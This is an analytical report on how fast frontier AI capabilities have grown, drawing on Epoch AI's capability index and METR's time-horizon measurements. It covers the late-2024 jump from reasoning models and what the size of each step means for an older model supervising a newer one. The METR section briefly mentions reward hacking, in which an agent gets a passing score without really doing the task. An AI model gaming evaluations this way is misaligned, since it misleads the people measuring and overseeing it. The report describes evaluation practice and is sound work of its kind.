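An older dataset from Epoch AI includes the original GPT-3.5, which Epoch AI dates to March 2022. That model scores 118.6 and GPT-4 scores 125.8, a step of only 7.2 points. The intervals are very wide, at 104 to 122 for GPT-3.5 and 115 to 133 for GPT-4. If the errors are independent, the step could be more than 20 points, or GPT-4 could even be slightly weaker, though experience with the two models makes that implausible. Epoch AI advises caution with any score from before 2023.

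The step was probably between 7 and 13 points, about the same size as the larger steps between well-known models since then. The index provides no good evidence that successive models used to be much further apart than they are now.

### The effect of release frequency

The size of a step depends on how often models come out as well as on how fast they improve:

average step = progress per year ÷ new records per year

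If the frontier rises by 14 points a year, the average step is 1.2 points with a new record every month and 7 points with two records a year. The models are equally capable at the end of the year in both cases.

From GPT-4 to o1-mini, the frontier rose by about 7 points a year, with a new record every 110 days on average. From o1-mini to Fable 5, it rose by about 15 points a year, with a new record every 53 days on average. The pace of progress and the frequency of records both roughly doubled, so the average step barely changed, from 2.1 points to 2.2. Step sizes alone therefore don't show that progress sped up.

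Comparing the best models available on two dates a fixed time apart avoids this problem. Since the start of 2024, the rise in the best score over six months has ranged from 3 points (mid-April to mid-October 2025) to 14 (mid-June to mid-December 2024). These figures are a better guide than the average step to what a six-month-old overseer would face. They also vary much more than the trend line suggests, because a six-month period that starts just before one large release and ends just after another includes both.

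The timing of releases can also affect the fitted trend. Epoch AI's line for reasoning models gives each record equal weight, so a burst of releases affects the line more than a quiet period of the same length. Interpolation corrects for this by joining each record to the next with a straight line and fitting the trend to the resulting daily scores, so that every day has equal weight. For the 13 records from o1-mini to Fable 5, this lowers the trend from 14.2 to 13.9 points a year. Release timing therefore has almost no effect on the recent trend, though it has a large effect on the steps.

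More frequent releases can still help with supervision, but only if the company replaces the supervising model along the way. If the same old model has to supervise the newest one after ten small steps, those steps are no safer than one large step of the same total size.

### The autumn 2026 models

Fable 5 still held the record on 1 September, almost three months after its release. By then the trend line had risen to about 165, nearly 3 points above Fable 5's score. Several stronger models came out in the autumn.

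Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an ECI score of 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Epoch AI has since revised Astra's score to 169. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, set a new record of 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra followed within days and scored about the same. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, places both models at the top of the index. However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, notes that GPT-6.2 Astra is three points behind Fable 5.2 on the index published by the testing company Artificial Analysis.

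Comparing these scores with the September table takes some care because Epoch AI changed its scoring method on 4 November. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Álvarez and Barry, 2026) describes the new method, which assigns probabilities to a range of plausible abilities for each model and can therefore estimate how likely one model is to be more capable than another. For models stronger than GPT-4, scores moved by only about 1 point on average. Astra's rose by 3, perhaps partly because Epoch AI had more benchmark results for it by then.

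The step from GPT-6 Astra to Fable 5.2 was about 5 points, larger than any record-to-record step since o1 but smaller than the two that came with the first reasoning models. GPT-6.2 Astra also scored about 5 points above GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's previous best.

Anthropic's own step is harder to determine because it depends on which earlier model Fable 5.2 is compared with. The step from Fable 5.1, its predecessor by name, was about 10 points, based on Fable 5.1's score of 164 under the old method. The step from Claude Opus 5.5 was probably closer to 5 or 6 points, because Opus 5.5 is probably just behind GPT-6 Astra. Under the new method, Bogaart and colleagues give Astra a 99% chance of being more capable than Fable 5.1, but only a 72% chance of being more capable than Opus 5.5.

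Epoch AI's September trend forecast a score of about 168 for mid-November, with a 90% interval from 164 to 174. GPT-6 Astra's score is close to this forecast, whether it is 166 or 169. Fable 5.2 is 6 points above the central forecast, at the top of the interval. The 13 records from o1-mini to Fable 5 were all within about 2.2 points of the trend line, partly because Epoch AI fitted the line to them.

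If the old trend still held, a single model would have about a 1 in 20 chance of scoring this high, and the chance that at least one of several autumn models would do so is somewhat higher. Bogaart and colleagues call Fable 5.2's result notable but "just one data point". GPT-6.2 Astra's similar score makes it less likely that Fable 5.2 was lucky on a few benchmarks, but it doesn't rule out a fault in the index that raises the scores of all the strongest models.

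*Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) describes one possible fault of this kind, in the treatment of perfect scores. A logistic curve approaches 100% but never reaches it, so no finite ability corresponds to a perfect score. Clipping replaces the 100% with a slightly lower number. The choice of number matters because the curve is almost flat near the top, where a tiny difference in score implies a large difference in ability. A model's results on other benchmarks reduce this effect, but the best models are the most likely to have perfect scores, so clipping is likely to affect their places on the index most. Fable 5.2 is so close to the edge of the forecast interval that a one-point change would put it clearly inside or outside.

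## Were reasoning models a jump?

A jump is a step clearly larger than the existing trend predicts over the same period. The obvious candidates are the steps to o1-mini and o1 in late 2024, both of which depended on the same change in training.

### What changed in training

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a model that works through a problem in writing, often at length, before it answers. This written working is called a chain of thought. Earlier models could also write one, but OpenAI used reinforcement learning to make o1 much better at it.

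In the usual form of this training, the model attempts a hard problem many times and a program checks each final answer. Training then makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. The problems therefore need answers a program can check, such as a number in mathematics or code that must pass a set of tests. OpenAI says o1 learned to notice its own mistakes, break difficult steps into simpler ones, and try another approach when the first failed.

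Reasoning models gave developers two new ways to use computing power. They could do more reinforcement learning or let the finished model write more before answering. In OpenAI's tests, o1's accuracy rose steadily with both.

The new training initially took much less computing power than pretraining. Estimates for the first reasoning models range from about 1% to 20% of the pretraining amount. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* cites an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek spent only about $1 million on this stage for its model R1. Producing answers, however, took much more computing power than before. According to Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, turning on extended reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 10 to 20 times as many tokens.

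### OpenAI's scores before and after

OpenAI and others compared the models on FrontierMath and three other well-known tests. AIME is a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, and GPQA Diamond has graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. ARC-AGI-1, from the nonprofit ARC Prize, consists of visual puzzles that most people find easy. The table gives scores in percent and lists the version of o3 that OpenAI announced in December 2024 separately from the one it released in April 2025.

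| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 | o3, announced | o3, released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9 | 45 | 74 | 97 | – |
| GPQA Diamond | 51 | 73 | 77 | 88 | 83 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 5 | – | 32 | 76–88 | 41–53 |
| FrontierMath | 2 at most | 2 at most | 2 at most | 25 | about 10 |

The AIME and GPQA scores for GPT-4o and the two o1 models are OpenAI's own and are based on a single attempt at each question. *OpenAI announces new o3 model* (2024) gives the scores on both tests for o3 as announced, and Beebom's *OpenAI releases o3, o4-mini reasoning AI model* gives the GPQA score for o3 as released. o1's ARC-AGI-1 score is from Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3*.

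The gain from GPT-4o to o1 varied greatly by benchmark. o1's odds of answering a question correctly were about 28 times GPT-4o's on AIME, but only about three times GPT-4o's on GPQA. PhD holders recruited by OpenAI scored just under 70% on GPQA, according to a report quoted by Human Progress.

Extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain on AIME. When OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts, GPT-4o's score rose only from 9% to 13%, while o1's rose from 74% to 83%. Choosing among 1,000 attempts with a learned scoring function raised o1's score to 93%. o1's training seems to have made the extra computation much more useful.

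Computation also had a large effect on o3's scores. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (ARC Prize, 2024) reports that o3 scored 76% with six attempts per puzzle and 88% with 1,024. ARC Prize estimates that the lower score cost about $26 per puzzle and the higher one $4,560, while a person could be paid about $5 to solve one. OpenAI had trained this version on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles. ARC Prize still considered the result a "step-function increase", since scores had taken four years to rise from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o.

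The o3 that OpenAI released was weaker than the one it had announced. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) says OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model with less computation available per answer. It scored 41% at the low setting and 53% at medium. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* reports that Epoch AI measured about 10% on FrontierMath. OpenAI had announced 25% for "aggressive" settings. OpenAI had also funded FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement.

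On the ECI, the released o3 scored 4.4 points above o1, which had come out four months earlier. At the new trend of 14 points a year, the expected gain over four months is 4.7 points. The released model was an ordinary step by that standard, although o3 had made some of the most surprising headlines of 2024.

These scores are now mainly of historical interest. OpenAI (2025) reports that the released o3 scored 98.4% on the next year's AIME when it could run Python code. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. That figure isn't directly comparable with those from 2024, because Epoch AI has since corrected 135 of the benchmark's problems and removed twelve, according to Digital Applied (2026).

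ARC Prize has replaced its puzzles twice. The released o3 scored under 3% on the second version, ARC-AGI-2. In December 2026, four teams in the ARC Prize competition passed 85% on it (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). On the third version, GPT-6 Astra scores either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on whether the test setup keeps the model's earlier reasoning (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

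### Epoch AI's test for an acceleration

A few dramatic scores could simply reflect the choice of benchmarks. In April 2026, Epoch AI looked for a change in the overall pace of progress using four measures. Two were the ECI and the logarithm of METR's time horizon. Epoch AI built the third from several mathematics benchmarks and the fourth from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code for unusual tasks.

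The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a single straight line, representing a constant pace. Another used one straight line for reasoning models and one for all others, so that both the level and the slope could differ. A third was a line that could change slope at a date chosen from the data. The other five accelerated, ranging from a line with a slight logarithmic bend, through quadratic, power-law and exponential curves, to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

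A more flexible curve nearly always fits past data better, even if the improvement comes only from fitting noise. Epoch AI therefore judged the curves by how well they predicted data they had not been fitted to. For the ECI, the researchers fitted every curve to the scores of models released up to June 2024 and compared the predictions with later scores. They then added the next model and repeated the process. Their main criterion, chosen in advance, was the average error over the following six months.

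Their main conclusions held up when they ran the analysis on record-setting models alone, on the big companies' main numbered releases, and on two versions of the data with one value per day. The conclusions also held up when they removed individual models, or a tenth of the days at a time, to see whether another curve would do better.

For the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best overall. Reasoning models had a one-off gain and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. For WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best, so there was no sign of acceleration.

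This is strong evidence that progress sped up, but weaker evidence of a jump. On each of the three measures, several of the curves that steepen gradually also predicted well. The difference matters for supervision because a gradual curve has no single large step. The two-line fit also benefits from hindsight, since nobody could have sorted models into these two groups before reasoning models existed.

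### Why another study dates the change to April 2024

Epoch AI had earlier found a break in the ECI trend on 8 April 2024, when the pace rose from about 8 points a year to about 15. This was five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models. The 90% interval for the date ran from March 2023 to August 2024, entirely before the release of o1-mini.

The type of curve that study fitted probably explains this. It used two straight lines that had to meet at the break, so the curve could not include a sudden jump. If scores jump in September and then rise steeply, the steeper line has to start well before September to reach the new level in time.

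The trend lines that Epoch AI published in September 2026 show how large this effect can be. The method doesn't force the two lines to meet, and on 12 September 2024 the line for reasoning models was about 4.7 points above the other. Because the gap grows by about 7.8 points a year, the lines cross about seven months earlier when extended backwards, in February 2024. Nothing unusual happened on the index that month. The April date is best read as a product of the method, not as evidence that something important changed that spring.

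### How large was the shift?

The 4.7-point gap between the lines equals about nine months of progress at the old rate of 6 points a year, or seven months at the earlier study's rate of 8 points a year.

Both figures rely on a trend line that includes models released after o1-mini. Only five records predate o1-mini, and a line through them rises by only about 2 points a year because the best score barely changed in the year after GPT-4. o1-mini was more than three years ahead of that line. With so few data points, this estimate reflects the pause after GPT-4 more than the size of o1-mini's improvement.

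o1-mini alone wasn't enough to prove that the old trend had ended. Its score of 136.6 was still within the 90% range for the next model on the old line, which went up to almost 138. The evidence became much clearer with o1 in December. It scored 142.7, about 8 points above the old line and more than 3 points above the top of the range.

Release dates give an estimate of the jump that doesn't depend on the scale. The first non-reasoning model to score higher than o1-mini was GPT-4.5, which came out five and a half months later. The lead might have lasted longer if no non-reasoning models had been trained on the outputs of reasoning models. Epoch AI suspects, for example, that xAI trained the standard version of Grok-3 this way.

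Another approach is to compare standard models with closely related reasoning models. The scores below are from the same September 2026 dataset.

| Standard model | Reasoning model | Days between releases | Step in ECI points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | o1 | 27 | 13.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 125 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | 25 | 6.6 |
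| Qwen3-235B Instruct (July 2025) | Qwen3-235B Thinking (July 2025) | 0 | 5.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (December 2024) | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 41 | 1.0 |

The middle value, 6.6 points, is about a year of progress at the old rate. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, so the two are unusually easy to compare. Their measured difference may still understate the step, because DeepSeek had partly trained V3 on the outputs of an earlier version of R1. The step from GPT-4o to o1 is the largest, partly because GPT-4o was no longer the best standard model. Gemini's small step shows that reasoning training didn't guarantee a large gain.

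Epoch AI also estimated how much more pretraining GPT-4o would have needed to match the reasoning models. The researchers fitted a curve relating computing power to scores for OpenAI's earlier models, then read off the amount corresponding to each reasoning model's score. Matching o1 on GPQA Diamond would have taken about nine times as much pretraining. Across three science and mathematics benchmarks, most estimates fell between 1 and 100 times, with a central value of about 10. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord puts each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 at about 100 times the pretraining, so a factor of 10 is roughly half such a step on a logarithmic scale.

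The faster pace eventually had a larger effect than the initial gain. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, the reasoning line was about 18 points above where the old line would have been. About a quarter of that gap existed in September 2024. At the old rate, the frontier would have reached Fable 5's score in 2029.

### Was it a general gain?

The acceleration may be partly or wholly a measurement artefact. The ECI and the mathematics index use similar statistical models, and Lewis presents evidence that newer benchmarks separate models more sharply, which could make steady progress look faster. This could account for part of the change in slope, but not for the differences between related models tested at about the same time, such as the two versions of Qwen3 released on the same day. Stretching the scale might change the size of the step between those two versions, but it can't remove it.

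It is harder to tell how far the gains extend beyond tasks with checkable answers. Epoch AI warns that its three accelerating measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where developers can easily use reinforcement learning. Even within GPQA Diamond, o1's gain over GPT-4o varied a lot by subject. Scores rose from 60% to 93% in physics and from 40% to 65% in chemistry, but only from 62% to 69% in biology. In OpenAI's own comparison, people strongly preferred o1-preview's answers to GPT-4o's in data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not in some writing tasks. At the end of 2024, *We are in a new paradigm of AI progress* argued that AI had improved only slightly at everyday tasks but hugely on technical tests.

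WeirdML V2 doesn't fit this explanation neatly, because a computer can check its answers too. Epoch AI suggests that it differs because models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools. The result may also reflect limited data, since there is only about a year of scores from before reasoning models. One benchmark is weak evidence, but this one suggests that a checkable answer is not enough to produce a faster trend.

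Other evidence points to a fairly broad gain. o1 beat GPT-4o in 54 of the 57 subjects in MMLU. Epoch AI compared standard and reasoning models across its collection of benchmarks and found essentially no improvement on only about 10% of them. Most of the others showed a gain of more than 5 percentage points. The benchmarks with little or no gain included GeoBench, which asks where a photo was taken, and a creative writing benchmark. But reasoning models did better on some other image tests and on one that asks for creative, open-ended answers. Benchmarks tend to have clear right answers, so these comparisons probably make the gain look broader than it was in everyday work.

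The label "reasoning models" also covers several changes made within a few months. Developers used more reinforcement learning, models wrote out longer reasoning, and companies used more computing power on each answer. Epoch AI says it can't cleanly separate these changes, but based on the Claude models, it attributes roughly half of the gain to training and half to longer reasoning. Ord attributes most of it to longer reasoning. The two estimates use some of the same data, but Ord compares models at the same answer length, whereas Epoch AI attributes all of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's improvement with extended reasoning turned off to training. Even in that mode, the model wrote two to three times as much as its predecessor, so Ord's comparison seems fairer.

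The best explanation is therefore a real gain across many technical tasks, largest in mathematics and physics. The shift in late 2024 counts as a jump because closely related models released weeks apart differed by about as much as the earlier trend would have produced in a year. It is less clear that reasoning training alone caused the faster pace that followed.

### Did anyone predict it?

The general idea was public before o1. ARC Prize notes that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, hinted in June 2023 that his company was working on combining language models with search. Researchers had also estimated how much extra computation per answer would make up for less training. Ord cites two such studies, from 2021 and 2023, which suggest that using about 1,000 times the computation per answer is equivalent to about 100 times as much training.

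The size of the gain still surprised people who followed the field closely. Interconnects wrote that even those who believed the rumours about OpenAI's reasoning work would not have expected o3's results on ARC-AGI. As late as June 2024, the common view was that the benchmark would be extremely hard to solve. Andrew White, a chemist at the nonprofit FutureHouse, said that observers had been disappointed by how little chatbots had improved at scientific work since GPT-4, and that o1 changed this. A trend line fitted in the summer of 2024 would not have predicted the gain either.

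Predictions improved after o1 was released. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that companies were spending so little on reinforcement learning that going from $0.1 million to $1 million was "enough to get huge gains". Epoch AI also expected much better results soon, for the same reason, and both predictions were correct.

### The expected slowdown

The same reasoning implied that the fast gains would end. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?*, from 2025, noted that OpenAI had used ten times as much computing power for o3's reasoning training as for o1's, though the models were only four months apart. If that growth continued, reasoning training would soon take up most of a company's training budget, perhaps within a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as the whole budget, about fourfold a year, and progress might slow.

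Ord made a more pessimistic version of the argument in November 2025. He estimated from OpenAI's graphs that raising a typical score from 20% to 80% takes 100 times as much computation per answer, or 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Developers could make such large increases only because they had started from almost nothing.

If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much computing power as pretraining, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining amount, or by about 9%. If it already uses as much as pretraining, the same increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times that amount, or 5.5 times as much. Ord thought that xAI had reached this equal split with Grok 4 in July 2025 and that other companies were close. He expected perhaps one or two more gains beyond GPT-5 before "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling".

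The ECI shows no slowdown so far. The best score rose by just under 15 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5, and at almost exactly the same rate from GPT-5 to Fable 5. In the year after Ord's forecast, it rose faster, from 153 for Gemini 3 Pro to 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, although Epoch AI changed its scoring method shortly before the second score.

Ord may still be right about reinforcement learning, because he forecast the returns to one input and the index measures the combined result of all of them. OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster in February 2026, which could have made up for weaker gains elsewhere. Epoch AI had also said that better data or training methods might keep reasoning models improving after growth in computing power slowed. Companies publish too little about their training to show which of these happened.

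## How much longer are the tasks each new model can complete?

METR's time horizon gives a clearer picture than an ECI score of the work a model can do, because it expresses capability in human working time. A model with a time horizon of one hour has a 50% chance of completing a software task that takes a skilled person an hour. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the forecast AI 2027, considers METR's measure the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

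### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR first times professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whom it pays to do each task as quickly as they can. They have about five years of experience on average. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, they earned extra for speed or success, and an attempt failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, a kind of average that limits the effect of one very slow person.

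An AI agent (a model with software tools) then attempts the same tasks six times each, and a program scores every attempt. METR's staff also look for reward hacking, in which a model gets a passing score without really doing the task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says evaluating one model takes at least one to two weeks. That can be as long as the gap between two releases, such as those of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.

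The last step is to fit a logistic curve to the results. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write METR's curve as:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person t minutes. The model's ability is α, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When p is 50%, the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes.

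Suppose a model's odds of success halve each time the length of a task doubles. If it completes 50% of one-hour tasks, it will complete 80% of 15-minute tasks, 33% of two-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

The natural unit for a step on this scale is a doubling:

doublings = log₂(new horizon ÷ old horizon)

Going from one hour to eight is three doublings. METR's original method estimates a separate β for each model, but Nguyen and Fithian confirm an earlier finding that a single β for all models predicts unseen results better. With a single β, each doubling of the horizon multiplies the odds of success on any task by the same factor, much as an ECI point does on a given benchmark.

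### What the number does not mean

A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, not how long it can work by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could share the work. METR wants tasks whose parts depend on each other, such as debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem.

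A model with a two-hour horizon may succeed consistently on some two-hour tasks and fail consistently on others, rather than having an even chance on each. GPT-5 attempted a group of tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A developer who couldn't tell these groups apart in advance would have to check everything.

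A 50% success rate is also a low standard for a model that has to be trustworthy. When METR first measured Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it put the 50% horizon at 14.5 hours and the 80% horizon at about one hour. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

Unlike most real work, METR's tasks come with clear instructions and need no knowledge of a particular project, so METR compares the people it times to new hires or freelancers. An experienced employee would probably be faster. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted real changes to open-source software. It did substantially worse when METR judged its work as a whole than when METR relied on the automatic tests that the human programmers had written for their own versions.

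### The record since GPT-2

The next table shows how the longest horizons have grown. The values for the first three models are from *AI Doubling Rate* and are based on METR's original tasks. The values from GPT-4 to GPT-5 are estimates METR published in January 2026, based on a larger set of tasks called Time Horizon 1.1. METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting in March 2026, and the values for the two Opus models include the correction.

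| Model | Release | Time horizon | 95% interval | Step in doublings | Months since model above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Feb 2019 | 2.4 seconds | – | – | – |
| GPT-3 (davinci-002) | May 2020 | 8.9 seconds | – | 1.9 | 15 |
| GPT-3.5 | Mar 2022 | 36 seconds | – | 2.0 | 22 |
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes | 2.5 | 12 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 3–10 minutes | 0.5 | 14 |
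| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes | 3.6 | 9 |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours | 1.0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 hours | 0.8 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours (January) | 0.6 (January) | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 12.0 hours | 5.3–66 hours | 1.3 | 2 |
| Best public model, new tasks | Nov 2026 (measured) | 27 hours | – | not comparable | – |

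The correction cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 14.5 hours to 12 and Opus 4.5's from 5.3 hours to 4.9. GPT-4's horizon is still about 4 minutes in Nguyen and Fithian's October 2026 analysis.

The largest step in the table, from GPT-4o to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, skips o1-preview, which came out between them and which METR also measured. The size of the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 depends on the task set. On the original set, GPT-4's horizon was 5.4 minutes, which would make the step 3.2 doublings instead of 2.5.

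The step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 shows how uncertain the recent figures are. The estimated time horizon rose from 293 to 719 minutes (about 12 hours), which is 1.3 doublings in 2.4 months. A pace of one doubling every four months would have produced 0.6. But *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Opus 4.6 an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Even if Opus 4.5's horizon were known exactly, the step could be anything from 0.1 doublings, which is almost no improvement, to 3.8, which is more than a year of progress at the four-month pace. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

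There was less sign of a jump in 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) had seen reasonable arguments that progress could be very fast that year if companies greatly expanded reinforcement learning, perhaps reaching an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5's horizon was less than half that. Greenblatt concluded that progress had been somewhat faster than before, without "any very large jumps".

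### Faster progress or different tasks?

In March 2025, METR estimated that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. The January 2026 estimate for recent models was a doubling about every four months.

Progress did speed up, but METR had also changed its tasks. It revised 53, added 73 and removed 15, which brought the total from 170 to 228. To separate the two effects, the next table gives the doubling time for each set of tasks over the same periods. METR didn't retest the oldest models, so its estimate for 2019 onwards on the new tasks uses those models' values from the old tasks.

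| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days |

On the original tasks, leaving out models from before 2023 shortens the doubling time by 31 days. Switching to the new tasks shortens it by another 34 days, so the change of tasks accounts for slightly more than half of the fall from seven months to about four. For models since 2024, the later starting date accounts for 87 days and the new tasks for only 20. These shares are approximate because the two sets of tasks don't cover exactly the same models.

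The new tasks made the trend steeper by lowering estimates at its start and raising them at its end. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, even though the models themselves had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, but considers them an improvement overall.

Nguyen and Fithian found another reason to be careful with the period since 2024. They replaced METR's assumption that each doubling of task length adds the same difficulty for an AI with a flexible curve, fitted using 228 tasks and 26 models. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, but rises fairly evenly outside that range. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

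The largest step in the record, from GPT-4o's horizon of 5 minutes to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's of 60, was 3.6 doublings, but about 2.6 of those lie in the range where difficulty hardly rises. Part of the acceleration in late 2024 is therefore probably an effect of the scale. The ECI also rose quickly over the same months, so there was a real gain too. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

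Errors in the human times have less effect on the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis, allowing for uncertain times and for people who failed a task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. One would expect this if the errors are similar for short and long tasks. For example, if every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles and the number of doublings between two models stays the same. The result could be different if METR's most skilled contractors did the hardest tasks, because long tasks would then look too short. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

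In November 2026, METR estimated that the length of tasks models can complete was doubling every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. After the January update, *METR Time Horizons* had already put the pace at tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It also predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, for much the same reason as Ord. That slowdown hasn't appeared in METR's figures, but there isn't clear evidence of further acceleration either. A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, longer than the 89 days METR had estimated for models since 2024.

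### Why the old tasks could not measure beyond 16 hours

To locate a model's 50% point, METR needs both tasks that the model completes and tasks that it fails. By early 2026 it was running out of tasks that models failed. Lee's April 2026 article *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* warned that the most famous chart in AI "might be obsolete soon". In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

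The tasks had to cover lengths from one second to more than 20 hours, and METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) says none took more than 30 hours. Because there are few tasks at each length, the estimated time horizon depends heavily on which kinds of work are common at that length. METR says this alone often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction.

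The estimates are less certain for the most capable models. If a model completes most of the longest tasks, the results give a minimum for its horizon but don't show how far above that minimum it is. Opus 4.6's interval therefore runs from a little under half the central estimate to 5.5 times it. Adding long tasks reduces this uncertainty. When METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the top of Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

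*How to game the METR plot* shows how a few tasks can determine a model's result. In March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed almost 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours. METR still put its time horizon at 59 minutes because the model failed every task of two to four hours, which lowered the whole curve. The critique mainly objects that people were drawing large conclusions about AI from only 14 samples.

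The human times are least reliable for the same long tasks. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the other 26. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. A comment under *You're gonna need a bigger boat* adds that most tasks longer than 16 hours aren't fully self-contained, so a test with longer tasks may also be less realistic.

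In April 2026, METR reported early results from MirrorCode, a benchmark on which agents completed some coding tasks that would take a person weeks, including reimplementing a 16,000-line codebase. These results show that the 16-hour limit came from METR's tasks, not from the models. They don't give any model a time horizon of several weeks, because a horizon requires success on half of a varied set of tasks.

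### The November 2026 update

METR replaced the old measurements with those in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new task set includes tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended work. On the new tasks with checkable answers, public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, these models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

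*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week. "About a work week" overstates 27 hours, which is about three and a half eight-hour days.

The 27-hour figure looks surprisingly low next to the 12 hours for Opus 4.6. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a record model released seven months after Opus 4.6 should reach about 46 hours. METR may have overestimated Opus 4.6, or the new tasks may be harder for their length. A true horizon of about 7 hours for Opus 4.6, which is well within its interval, would remove the discrepancy. The two figures are 1.2 doublings apart, but that gap is not a reliable measure of the step between the models.

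Cotra's forecasts also show how noisy measurements can cause confusion. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. After METR published its estimate for Opus 4.6, Cotra called the January software forecasts "much too conservative". The November figure is close to the original prediction, although it comes from different tasks.

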